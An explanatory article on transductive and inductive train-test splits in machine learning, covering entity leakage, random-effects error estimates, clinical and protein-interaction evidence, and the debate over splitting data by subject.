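# Inductive and transductive train-test splits: testing whether AI systems generalise to entities they have not seen

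## What is the difference between a transductive and an inductive split?

A train-test split divides a dataset into a training set, from which a machine-learning system learns, and a test set, on which its developers then score it. The system has had no access to the answers in the test set, so the score estimates how well it will do on later data. The kind of later data depends on how the developers made the split, because most datasets contain many records about the same entities, such as people, proteins, organisations or software tools. In a *transductive* split, every entity in the test set also appears in the training set, so the score estimates performance on new cases involving entities the system has already seen. An *inductive* split reserves some entities for the test set alone, and the score estimates performance on entities the system has not seen.

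Both estimates can be correct, but only one may be useful for a given application. A bookshop that recommends titles to its existing customers needs the transductive figure. A company that screens its AI model's inputs for attacks needs the inductive figure, because even a careful transductive estimate doesn't measure performance on attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.

### Twenty-five messages, split two ways

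Suppose a company wants a detector for scam messages and has 25 messages, five from each of five users. An employee has labelled each message "scam" or "ordinary", and the detector has to predict this label. A message and its label form a *record*, which is one example in the dataset. A user is an *entity*, a unit that can appear in more than one record. In other datasets the entity may be a patient, a protein, a tool, a family of attacks or an AI model.

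| User | Labels of messages 1 to 5 (S = scam, O = ordinary) | Test messages in a random split of records | Test messages in a split by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | S O O O S | 2 | none |
| Ben | O O O O O | 1, 4 | none |
| Cleo | S S O S S | none | none |
| Dev | O O S O O | 3 | none |
| Eve | O S O O S | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Both splits put 20 messages in the training set and five in the test set. The random split takes its test messages from Ana, Ben, Dev and Eve, each of whom also has three or four messages in training, so it is transductive. The split by user is inductive, because training includes nothing that Eve wrote. (Many datasets also have a third part, the validation set, on which developers choose settings before they touch the test set.)

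A split is inductive only with respect to a particular kind of entity, called the *held-out unit*, which here is the user. If Eve and Cleo both forward the same fake parcel notice, the split by user is still transductive with respect to scam templates, and the score is weak evidence of how the detector would handle a new template. A description of an inductive split is therefore incomplete unless it names the held-out unit.

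In Cleo's row, four of the five messages are scams, so a detector that recognises her way of signing off can label most of her messages correctly without learning anything about scams. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the benchmark but isn't what the benchmark is meant to test, is a *shortcut*. *Leakage* is information available in training that will not be available in the use the score should predict. Cleo's training messages therefore leak if the detector will be used to classify strangers' messages, but not if it will go on classifying Cleo's.

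Some models cannot be tested on an inductive split. *KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes the conventional design for databases of facts, in which each entity has its own vector of learned numbers, called an *entity embedding*. Training adjusts Ana's vector using Ana's records. Eve has no records in training, so the model has no trained vector to use for her. The paper proposes a model, also called KEPLER, that instead computes the vector from a written description of the entity, which can be available even for an entity that was not in training.

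### Why a random split is nearly always transductive

Randomly holding out a fifth of the records almost always produces a transductive split. Suppose each record goes into the test set with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If a test record belongs to a user with m records in total, that user is new to the system only if the other m − 1 records are also in the test set, which has probability 0.2^(m−1). This is 20% for a user with two records, 4% for three, 0.16% for five, and about one in two million for ten.

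If the test set must contain exactly five of the 25 messages above, the chance is even smaller. If one of Eve's messages is in the test set, the other four places can be filled from the remaining 24 messages in 10,626 ways, and only one of those uses Eve's other four messages.

In a larger dataset, a few entities can still have all their records land in the test set by chance. With 1,000 users, five records each and 20% of records held out, the expected number of such users is 1,000 × 0.2^5, or 0.32. About 73% of shuffles produce none and are transductive in the strict sense. Most of the rest produce one, whose five records barely affect an average over roughly a thousand.

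The exception is an entity with a single record. If m is 1, the formula gives a probability of 1, so the user is new whenever the record is in the test set. A dataset with one record per user is therefore inductive with respect to users under any split. Real datasets tend to mix one-time and repeat users. If half the records come from one-time users and half from users with five records, about 50% of the records in a random test set will involve a new user. The overall score then averages performance on new users and on users already seen in training, which readers would probably want to see separately.

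Data cleaning often removes the records that would have made a split more inductive. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) describes k-core pruning, which removes users and items with fewer than k recorded interactions. With k = 5, every remaining user has at least five records, so the chance that a test record belongs to a new user is at most 0.16%. The paper also describes splitting each user's history at random, which by design puts part of every user's history into training.

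### Two meanings of "transductive"

The word "transductive" has an older meaning that is still in use. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, used "transduction" for a way of making predictions, which *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013) defines as "inference from particular to particular". The algorithm receives labelled training points and unlabelled test points, and it has to predict the labels of those test points only. Induction requires a general rule that can classify any future point.

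In *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) trace transduction to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974. They justify it by what they call Vapnik's principle, that one should not solve a harder problem as an intermediate step in solving an easier one. If the company only wants labels for a hundred messages already in its inbox, it does not need a rule for every possible message.

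Having the test inputs in advance can help. Suppose scam messages and ordinary messages form two clusters, and only a handful of messages have labels. The algorithm can use the hundred unlabelled messages to find the gap between the clusters and draw its boundary there. This relies on what Chapelle and colleagues call the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster tend to share a class. Where the assumption fails, unlabelled data can make the predictions worse.

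The gain comes with a narrower claim. The formal set-up in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) has a fixed collection of m + u examples, of which m are chosen at random to receive labels, and the goal is a low average error on the remaining u. This set-up does not cover examples from outside the collection. *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (2009) also includes a variant, which it attributes to Vapnik, in which the training and test points are independent random draws, but the algorithm still has the unlabelled test points beforehand.

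So Vapnik's sense concerns whether the test *inputs* are known during training. The entity sense concerns whether the test *entities* occur in training. The 25 messages show how the two come apart:

- Under the random split, the company trains a detector on the 20 training messages and then runs it on the other five. The split is transductive in the entity sense. The learning is inductive in Vapnik's sense, because the detector is a general rule and the test messages played no part in its training.
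- Under the split by user, the company adds the text of Eve's five messages, without their labels, to the training data. The learning is now transductive in Vapnik's sense, although training still contains no labelled record of Eve's.

The second arrangement occurs in practice when researchers predict which drugs bind to which proteins. They may give a model the chemical similarities between the test drugs and the training drugs, but no known interactions for the test drugs. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via an Ensemble of Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) calls such a model transductive and notes that it has to be retrained to make predictions for a drug outside that test set. A reader who knows only the entity sense of "transductive" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the test drugs had known interactions in training.

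Both senses of "transductive" apply to a task that made the word common in graph learning, classifying the papers in a single citation network. Each paper is a node, each citation is a link, the paper's words are its features and its research field is its label. The model trains on the whole network with some of the labels missing. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (Akula, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for node classification in general, where all nodes and their features are available throughout and only the labels of the validation and test nodes are hidden. The split is transductive in Vapnik's sense because the test inputs are known, and in the entity sense because every test paper is present in the training network. The two senses coincide here because each paper is both an entity and a record, so people who learned the word from citation networks have had little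 reason to notice that it has two meanings.

A split with a separate test network can be inductive in Vapnik's sense but not in the entity sense. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) illustrates inductive learning with a network of co-authors. The training graph covers 2000 to 2004, and the test graph, which the model cannot access during training, covers 2005 to 2007. This is inductive in Vapnik's sense, but the example doesn't exclude researchers who published in both periods, and they would be nodes in both graphs. The entity sense matters for testing how a system copes with new users, tools or attacks.

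### Records that join two entities

A message has one sender, who is either new or known. But many records join two entities, such as a drug and a protein or a user and a film, so a test record can contain one new entity and one known one. The standard terms for these cases come from *knowledge graphs*, databases that store facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, for example (*Good Will Hunting*, nominated for, Best Actor). The usual task is link prediction, in which a model fills in a missing fact.

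Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Inductive Link Prediction Using Hyper-Relational Facts*, give definitions that cover most of the cases. Let K be the set of entities that occur in the training facts, and let N be a set of entities that do not. For a test fact with head h and tail t:

- the setting is transductive if h and t both belong to K;
- it is *semi-inductive* if one belongs to K and the other to N;
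- it is *fully inductive* if both belong to N.

In their example, the training data includes *Good Will Hunting*, Matt Damon, the Best Actor award and a few other entities. Predicting that *The Martian*, which is not in the training data, was nominated for Best Actor is semi-inductive. Predicting its genre, science fiction, is fully inductive if that genre is also missing from the training data.

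In the fully inductive case, the model receives some facts about the new entities at test time, such as who directed which film. The model reasons from these facts, called the *inference graph*, which must exclude the facts in the test set. In the semi-inductive case, Ali and colleagues supply no such facts, and their model works from a text description of the new entity. Other researchers supply a few known facts that connect the new entity to old ones, a variant called k-shot learning.

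Papers use these terms inconsistently. Ali and colleagues compare eight named set-ups from earlier papers, in which "inductive" alone refers to three different tasks: predicting links from new entities to known ones, links among new entities, or a mixture of both. Papers have also used "out-of-sample", "unseen entities" and "inductive" for the same task. PyKEEN's *Inductive Link Prediction*, a guide to a widely used software library for knowledge graphs, cites Ali and colleagues' scheme but counts links between two new entities as semi-inductive if those entities join an existing graph. Under the definitions above, such links are fully inductive. The only safe way for a reader to tell which split a paper uses is to check which entities occur in each part of the data.

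In all of these settings, the entities may be new, but relations such as "directed by" or "parent of" have normally appeared in training. Zhu (2024), in *Learning Representations for Reasoning*, adds a harder setting in which the relation types are also new. He illustrates the difference with family trees. A model trained on the British royal family and tested on the Curie family deals with new people but familiar relations. If it is tested instead on a tree of deep learning researchers, both the people and the relations are new. Abstract structure might still carry over, for instance that some relations are symmetric, or that two relations in sequence amount to a third.

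### The same idea in other fields

Several fields arrived at the distinction under names of their own.

| Field | Typical entity | Entities shared between training and test | Entities held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph learning | node | transductive | inductive |
| Recommendation | user or item | warm start | cold start |
| Medicine | patient | record-wise split | subject-wise split |
| Statistics | group | ordinary cross-validation | grouped cross-validation |

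The names used in different fields match only roughly. "Cold start" mainly refers to the practical problem of what to recommend to someone who has just signed up, though people often extend it to users with a short history. Recommendation researchers also use the graph terms. Mancino and colleagues call an evaluation inductive if it involves unseen users, unseen items or both, and they describe transductive evaluation as the dominant practice in their field. In medicine, the issue arises because one patient may contribute dozens of scans or hours of sensor readings, which a record-wise split spreads across the training and test sets.

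Testing on later data does not guarantee that the entities are new, though people sometimes treat a split by time as a substitute for an inductive split. If each user's history is split chronologically, every user remains in the training set. If the whole dataset is split at a single date, the only new users in the test set are those who first appear after that date.

### Cross-validation and AUROC

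A score from one test set of five messages depends heavily on which five they are. *Cross-validation* reduces that dependence. The evaluator divides the dataset into k parts, called folds, and trains the system k times, leaving out a different fold each time. The evaluator tests each trained system on the fold left out, then averages the k scores, so every record is used for testing once. Ordinary cross-validation assigns records to folds at random, so it is nearly always transductive, for the same reason that a single random split is. Grouped cross-validation assigns whole entities to folds. With the 25 messages and five folds, the evaluator trains the system on four users and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each user has been left out once.

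A common score for detectors is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of scams the detector catches against the share of ordinary messages it flags by mistake, as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive (here a scam) higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

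Suppose the detector gives Eve's two scams scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and her three ordinary messages scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a scam and an ordinary message. The scam scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the company can find a good threshold for a new user in advance.

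In grouped cross-validation, AUROC can be undefined for some folds. Ben sent no scams, so the fold that holds him out has no pairs of a scam and an ordinary message to compare. The evaluator can skip Ben, which loses the evidence on whether the detector wrongly flags his messages, or pool the scores from all five folds and compute one AUROC. But pooling compares Ana's scams with Ben's ordinary messages, and those scores come from two separately trained detectors that may score on different scales.

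## Why do models score higher on entities they have seen, and when is that legitimate?

A model tends to score higher on an entity it has seen because something it learned from that entity's training records also holds for its test records. The higher score is misleading only if the deployed system will have no such records to learn from. It would be misleading for a screening test given to people on their first visit to a clinic, but not for a blood-pressure monitor that collects a month of its owner's readings before anyone relies on it.

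### How familiarity helps

Sometimes the model learns a quantity particular to the entity. Suppose it predicts blood pressure from posture, time of day and recent exercise, and one patient's readings are always 15 points above what those factors would suggest. The model can learn this offset from a few of the patient's training readings, and adding it improves later predictions for the same patient. The offset is real information, but it doesn't help predict anyone else's blood pressure.

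When the labels are categories, the model can learn how often each label applies to an entity. In the previous section's example, Cleo mostly sent scams. A detector that ignored the text and labelled all of Cleo's messages scams and everyone else's ordinary would be right on 19 of the 25 messages, compared with 16 for a detector that labelled every message ordinary. Models that predict whether two proteins interact can similarly learn which proteins appear mostly in positive pairs.

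Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, illustrates how strong this cue can be. The data are synthetic, with 40 subjects, three records each, and predictors that are mostly noise. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.54 on held-out subjects. Korkmaz then added one feature, the share of each subject's records labelled "case", and the AUROC rose to 0.92. This share includes the label the model has to predict, so a real model could not gain that much from a subject's other records.

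A model can use an offset or a label frequency only if it can identify whose record it has. Some datasets supply an identifier. In others, the model may recognise the entity from incidental features, such as a voice, a gait or the staining of a microscope slide. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the evaluator holds out one person at a time, accuracy is roughly 50%, because the slow healthy person looks ill and the fast patient looks healthy. But if each person has ten records and the evaluator splits the records at random, accuracy is 100%, because the model can identify each person by their speed and learn, for example, that the one who walks at 0.4 metres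 per second is healthy.

Real measurements can identify an entity just as well. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes classifiers trained to predict which participant produced each movement record, instead of the participant's diagnosis. With a random split of the records, their mean accuracy was 1.00.

Even if a model can identify people, a diagnostic model may not be doing so. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They took voice recordings from 22 participants in mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, and shuffled the diagnoses between people. Each person's recordings still shared one label, but the label was now unrelated to the disease, so a classifier that had learned only about Parkinson's would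 have an AUROC of about 0.5. When records were split at random between training and test sets, the AUROCs from 1,000 shuffles centred on 0.95. The AUROC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the same range, so the classifier had learned little or nothing beyond how to identify the participants.

The effect was weaker in larger groups of up to 240 people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. The larger groups also included people with as few as ten recordings, compared with a minimum of 100 in the smaller groups, which would also weaken the effect.

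### The size of the gap in a simple model

A *random-effects model* shows how much a familiar entity should help. Let y be the number that the system has to predict for one record of entity i, and write

y = f(x) + u_i + e.

Here f(x) is the part that depends on the record's measured features x in the same way for every entity, u_i is the entity's own offset, and e is noise that differs from record to record. The offsets have mean zero and variance s_u² across entities. The noise has mean zero and variance s_e², and all these quantities are independent of one another. Assume the system already has the correct f and the two variances, and can identify each record's entity. It then has only each entity's offset left to learn.

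For a new entity, the best guess at the offset is zero. The system misses both the offset and the noise, so its expected squared error is

s_e² + s_u².

For an entity with n training records, the system can subtract f(x) from each label, which leaves n values of u_i + e. Call their average r. It differs from u_i by an error with variance s_e²/n, so taking r at face value would overreact to noise when n is small. The best linear estimate of the offset is w × r, where

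w = n s_u² / (s_e² + n s_u²).

The weight w is near zero when the records are few and noisy, and approaches one as they accumulate. The uncertainty that remains about the offset has variance (1 − w)s_u², which equals s_u²s_e²/(s_e² + n s_u²). The test record brings noise of its own, so the expected squared error is

s_e² + s_u²s_e² / (s_e² + n s_u²).

Subtracting this from the error for a new entity gives a gap of w × s_u². If both variances are 1 and the entity has ten training records, w is 10/11 and the expected error is 1 + 1/11, or about 1.09, compared with 2.00 for a new entity. The error measured on a random split would therefore be a little over half the error on new entities.

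The table varies n and the variance of the offsets, while the noise variance stays at 1.

| Variance of offsets, s_u² | New entity | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The last column is the same in every row. With 100 training records per entity, a transductive test gives 1.01 whether a test on new entities would give 1.10 or 11.00. No standard correction can convert a transductive score into an inductive one, because the gap depends on how much entities differ, and that can't be worked out from the transductive score alone.

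The table also shows that where entities differ a lot, a single training record removes most of the extra error (the error falls from 11.00 to 1.91). The weight w reaches one half when n equals s_e²/s_u², which is one record if the variances are equal and ten if the variance of the offsets is a tenth of the noise variance. Leaving only one or two of a person's records in training does not make a test approximately inductive.

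A real system has to learn f from a limited number of entities, which adds error for new ones. Training on more entities reduces this added error but not s_u². Better features can reduce s_u² because they move part of the offset into f(x). For example, if heavier patients have higher blood pressure, recording weight shrinks the unexplained difference between patients. A system that cannot tell which entity a record belongs to gains nothing from having seen that entity before, so its gap is zero. The formula applies to squared error on a numerical label, so it doesn't predict a particular difference in AUROC.

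### Gaps measured on people's records

*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) compared the two kinds of split on C-NMC 2019, a public set of blood-cell images for detecting acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Its training set has 10,661 images from 73 people. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.920 with the images split at random and 0.880 with each person's images kept on the same side of the split. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, scored 0.916 and 0.878 on the same two splits.

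Both classifiers used frozen features. A network pretrained on other images converted each cell image into 1,280 numbers, and it was not trained further on the leukaemia data. Albzour expects a larger gap for networks trained directly on the cell images, since they could adapt to the look of one patient's slides, but did not test this. The study did not test images from another site either. A second set of 28 unseen patients came from the same acquisition pipeline, yet LightGBM's AUROC on them was only 0.744. This drop from the cross-validation score was more than three times the drop from changing the split, so keeping patients apart did not make cross-validation reliably predict performance on the second set. With 28 patients the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the best model ran from 0.767 to 0.934.

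Published results on the same dataset reach 97.89% accuracy with images split at random, while Albzour's best model averaged 81.8% on the 28 unseen patients. The models differ as well as the splits, so leakage may not explain the whole 16-point gap.

The gap can be much larger than 0.04. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. They used the same model and number of folds throughout, and changed only whether a speaker's recordings could fall on both sides of the split. AUROC was 0.892 when recordings were split at random and 0.693 when each speaker's recordings were kept on one side. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.087 to 0.330 and a single division of the speakers into folds gave an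 average AUROC of 0.780.

In a second dataset, the model's apparent skill disappeared when it was tested on new patients. The dataset has about 140 recordings from each of 42 Parkinson's patients, and the task is to predict a severity score. Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured performance with R², the share of variance that a model explains. Always predicting the average gives an R² of zero, and doing worse than that gives a negative value. The model's R² was 0.105 with a random split and −0.037 when no patient was in both the training and test sets. Its predictions for unseen patients depended mostly on age, which differs between patients but is constant for each of them in these data. They conclude that the random-split score came largely from learning who each patient was. In the formula, this means that the offsets were large and the voice features contributed almost nothing to f.

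Overlapping data can also inflate the random-split score. Researchers often cut a sensor recording into short windows, and if neighbouring windows overlap, a random split puts some of the same raw data in both the training and test sets. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separates this effect from familiarity with the patient. The task is to forecast the forces under a walking person's feet a fraction of a second ahead, using recordings from 165 people. The table gives the error of five models as a fraction of the variance in the training data. The middle column comes from a split that removes all overlap but keeps other parts of the test recordings in the training set.

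| Model | Random windows | No overlapping data | Patients held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (a recurrent neural network) | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Ridge regression | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Repeating the last observed value | 2.922 | 2.921 | 2.932 |

For the GRU, overlapping data account for about 23% of the difference between the first and last columns. Most of the rest seems to come from training on the same patient. Subramanian checked this with the 54 people who had more than one recording. The GRU's error on a new recording was 0.218 when training included no recordings of that patient and 0.156 when it included a different one. The method that repeats the last value does not use the training data, and its error hardly changes between the columns.

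The split also changes the ranking of the models. The GRU is the best of the five with random windows but the worst of the three neural networks with patients held out, so the split can affect both which model a developer chooses and how good it looks. Subramanian tested whether the networks' internal representations identified patients and found no significant evidence that they did after correcting for multiple tests. The results support the claim that familiarity helps, but they don't show that the networks memorised identities.

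An average over new people can also hide large differences between them. Under the random-effects model with both variances equal to 1, the expected squared error is 2 for a new person with a typical offset of 1, but 5 for one with an offset of 2. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows similar variation in constructed data that imitate brain recordings from 30 people. Accuracy is 97.0% with a random split and 71.0% with people held out, and individual accuracies range from 50% to 95%.

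### The 2017 exchange over splitting by subject

Most medical researchers who now recommend never putting the same patient in both the training and test sets cite Saeb and colleagues, who argued that test data should relate to training data in the same way that data from clinical use will. A system that will diagnose new patients must therefore be tested on new patients, but if it will predict the future state of a patient it already monitors, the evaluator can split that patient's records by time.

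Their main experiment used smartphone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the activity. When records were split at random, its error was about 2%, even when the dataset contained only two people. When nobody's records appeared in both the training and test sets, the error was 27% for two people, and fell to around 7% when the forest trained on 29 people and was tested on the thirtieth. Everyone did all six activities, so label frequency probably explains little of the gap between the two splits, and it is more likely that the forest had learned how particular people move.

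Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions. The 28 papers that split records at random reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for papers that kept each subject's records entirely in either the training set or the test set. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups of papers studied different problems.

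The journal, *GigaScience*, published a companion piece, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), with separate sections by two of the paper's reviewers and its original authors. Max Little's section argues that splitting by subject can also mislead.

Little's central argument assumes a different model of the data, in which each record is generated by picking a person at random from a group and then drawing from that person's own distribution. The records are then independent and identically distributed, even though they cluster by person. Any random split preserves this property, so ordinary cross-validation is valid. Splitting by person breaks it, because the training and test sets then come from different people with different distributions. As evidence, he compared each Parkinson's patient's values of one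 voice feature with everyone else's, and the distributions differed significantly for every patient. Successive records from the same patient had an average correlation of only 0.06, which he took as a sign that they were effectively independent.

In the random-effects model, this argument holds only if future records come from the same fixed group of people, as Little's picture requires. The system has then already had a chance to learn each person's offset, and the relevant error is 1.09. If a future record comes from a new patient, the offset is new too, and the error is 2.00. The training and test distributions do differ, but a clinic will face the same mismatch with each new patient, so a test of diagnosis ought to include it.

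The low correlation doesn't rule out the dependence that affects the split either. Within one patient's records, u_i is constant, so it drops out of a correlation calculated around that patient's own mean, and the average correlation could be zero however large s_u² is. The dependence appears only when one compares patients. After f(x) is subtracted, two records from the same patient have a correlation of s_u²/(s_u² + s_e²), which is 0.5 in the worked example.

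Little also suggested that splitting by subject makes models underfit. If a held-out person shows a pattern that nobody else in the data shows, no model could have learned it. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that f is known. If f is instead an unknown constant that the system estimates from k people with many records each, the expected error for a new person becomes s_e² + s_u²(1 + 1/k).

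Suppose both variances are 1 and the dataset has four people. Two-fold cross-validation by person trains on two of them and gives an expected error of 2.50. A system trained on all four would have an error of 2.25 on new people, so the estimate is too high by 0.25. A random split gives about 1.00, which is too low by 1.25. With 30 people and one left out at a time, cross-validation by person overestimates the error by only about 0.001. Real models have more to learn than a constant, so training on fewer people could raise their error more, but this effect should shrink as the number of people grows.

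Chaibub Neto and colleagues later found signs of underfitting when they split the data by subject, but they concluded that underfitting alone does not account for the gap. It can't explain why their classifiers still scored far above chance when the labels were shuffled and the records were split at random.

Some of Little's other objections are stronger. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can score well by detecting age instead of disease, and splitting by subject doesn't prevent this. In the formula, the effect of age is part of f(x), which carries over from person to person within the dataset. Splitting by subject removes only the advantage of having seen the same people in training. Little also recommended running both kinds of split and treating a large discrepancy as a sign of a confound. This is sensible, because the discrepancy estimates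 the size of that advantage. He also warned that estimates from a few very different individuals have a large spread.

Gaël Varoquaux's section of the companion piece comes close to resolving the dispute. He writes the label as the sum of an effect of the measured data, an effect of confounds such as subject membership, and noise, a more general form of the random-effects model. If the system will be used on new subjects, the evaluator should average the error over possible subjects and must keep each subject's records on one side of the split. If the system will predict a known subject's future, the evaluator should take the subject as given and include that subject's records on both sides.

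Saeb and colleagues agreed with Varoquaux and rejected Little's three criticisms. They replied that, with a small random split, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose, and they urged researchers to avoid random splits for diagnosis. The formula supports them for this use. Some recent work treats the question as settled. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that subjects should be kept apart.

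### When a transductive split is the right test

Testing on familiar entities is most clearly legitimate when the set of entities is closed. A factory that will only ever run the system on its own 12 turbines needs the error for those turbines. In the worked example, holding turbines out would give an error of 2.00 instead of the true 1.09, and the factory might reject a system that would have worked well. It might also choose the wrong model, as the change in ranking in Subramanian's results suggests.

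Overlap can also be legitimate when a system looks up an entity's past records. *TemMed-Bench* (2025) tests models that interpret medical images with the help of retrieved cases, and the same patient can appear in both the test set and the retrieval collection. The paper defends this overlap by noting that clinicians often want to see a patient's other visits. In 185 of 2,000 test cases (9.25%), the top retrieved case came from the same patient. The defence applies only to patients with earlier visits on file.

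In a third case, developers calibrate the system on each user before use, for instance with a few sample recordings. The test should then use as much calibration data per user as users will provide. If users will supply three records but the system trains on 100 from each test user, the score in the worked example would be 1.01, while users would get 1.25. To avoid this, the evaluator can keep a group of users out of the main training, calibrate the system on the first three records from each, and test it on their later records. This is still a transductive split by the definition in the previous section, because the system has learned from every test user before the test, but it has learned only as much as it would in use.

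The order of the records also matters. Saeb et al. and Varoquaux both point out that a random split is wrong even for predicting a known patient's future, because it lets the model learn from later records to predict earlier ones. Someone who knows a patient was ill in May and July can easily guess the diagnosis for June. A system used in June would have records only up to May, so the evaluator should train on earlier records and test on later ones.

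Many systems serve both familiar and new entities. If 30% of future records come from new users and the rest from users with ten earlier records, the expected error in the worked example is 0.7 × 1.09 + 0.3 × 2.00, or about 1.36. That average shifts if the share of new users changes after launch, which is another reason to report the two errors separately.

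## What changes when each record joins two entities?

If each record joins two entities, a test record can contain two entities seen in training, one or none, and models tend to do worse the fewer it contains. Much of the evidence comes from work on protein–protein interactions, where a model uses the amino-acid sequences of two proteins to predict whether they bind to each other. The proteins are the entities, and each labelled pair is a record.

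### Three classes of test pair

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, divided test pairs into three classes:

- C1: both proteins occur in the training set, though not together;
- C2: only one of them occurs in the training set;
- C3: neither does.

These three classes are the transductive, semi-inductive and fully inductive cases defined earlier. Park and Marcotte ran seven prediction methods on yeast and human data, and scores differed significantly between the classes with every method. Ordinary cross-validation did not reveal these differences because more than 99% of its test pairs were C1, so its scores closely matched the C1 scores.

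Ding, Tang and Guo (2016), in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, later tested their method on the same yeast data. The method's AUROC was 0.82 both in cross-validation and on C1 pairs, but 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3. Li and Ilie (2017), in *SPRINT*, compared five methods on Park and Marcotte's data and also found that performance fell from C1 to C2 and again from C2 to C3.

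The random-effects model from the previous section extends naturally to pairs. Write

y = f(x_i, x_j) + u_i + u_j + e,

where f is the part that depends on the features of both proteins, and u_i and u_j are the two proteins' own offsets. If the system knows f and has many training records for each familiar protein, the expected squared error is about s_e² for a C1 pair, s_e² + s_u² for C2 and s_e² + 2s_u² for C3. With both variances equal to 1, that gives errors of 1, 2 and 3. Ding and colleagues' AUROCs don't fall in equal steps like this. Nearly all the loss comes with the first unfamiliar protein, so their method seems to have gained very little from knowing only one member of a pair.

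Cross-validation would still be a good guide if most of the pairs that biologists want to predict were C1 (both proteins familiar). Park and Marcotte checked this for all 240.8 million possible pairs from the 21,946 human protein-coding genes. They counted a protein as familiar if it had a high-confidence interaction in HIPPIE, a database that combines ten others. On that basis, 19.2% of the pairs were C1, 49.2% were C2 (one protein familiar) and 31.6% were C3 (neither familiar). These percentages are consistent with about 44% of proteins being familiar, since 0.44² is 0.19.

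The shares depend on the database and its date. For *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) downloaded a later version of HIPPIE that covered 17,269 proteins, about 85% of the 20,353 in their human proteome. By the same calculation, about 72% of pairs are in C1, 26% in C2 and 2% in C3. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2012 shares, because Park and Marcotte counted only high-confidence interactions. But a developer who quotes the 2012 shares today would probably understate how many pairs are in C1.

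### How much data a fully inductive split discards

Suppose a dataset contains all 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 proteins, and the evaluator holds out 200 proteins. Of the pairs, 319,600 (64%) join two of the remaining 800 proteins, 160,000 (32%) join a remaining protein to a held-out one, and 19,900 (4%) join two held-out proteins. In general, holding out a share q of the entities divides the pairs into shares of (1 − q)², 2q(1 − q) and q².

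The evaluator trains on pairs from the 64% and tests on the 4%. A fully inductive split must exclude the remaining 32% from both sets, because each of those pairs joins a training protein to a held-out one. Training on them would expose the model to held-out proteins, and testing on them would include proteins it saw in training. The evaluator can still use them for a separate C2 score.

| Proteins held out | Both remaining (C1) | One held out (C2) | Both held out (C3) |
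|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 33% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

An evaluator who wants the usual ratio of four training records to one test record has to hold out a third of the proteins and loses 44% of the data.

Real datasets contain only some of the possible pairs, so the share of records lost in splitting varies. Bernett and colleagues divided the human proteome into three parts for training, validation and testing. They had to leave out about 60% of HIPPIE's 689,735 interactions because these joined proteins in different parts. A random split into three equal parts would have lost about 67%.

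In *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction*, Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025) instead split a yeast dataset of about 11,200 protein pairs at random, then deleted every training pair that involved a protein from the test fold. A large test fold would have removed most of the training set, so they used 50 small folds for this split and three large ones for the ordinary random split. This kept the training sets similar in size, so that a smaller training set would not explain a lower score on unseen proteins.

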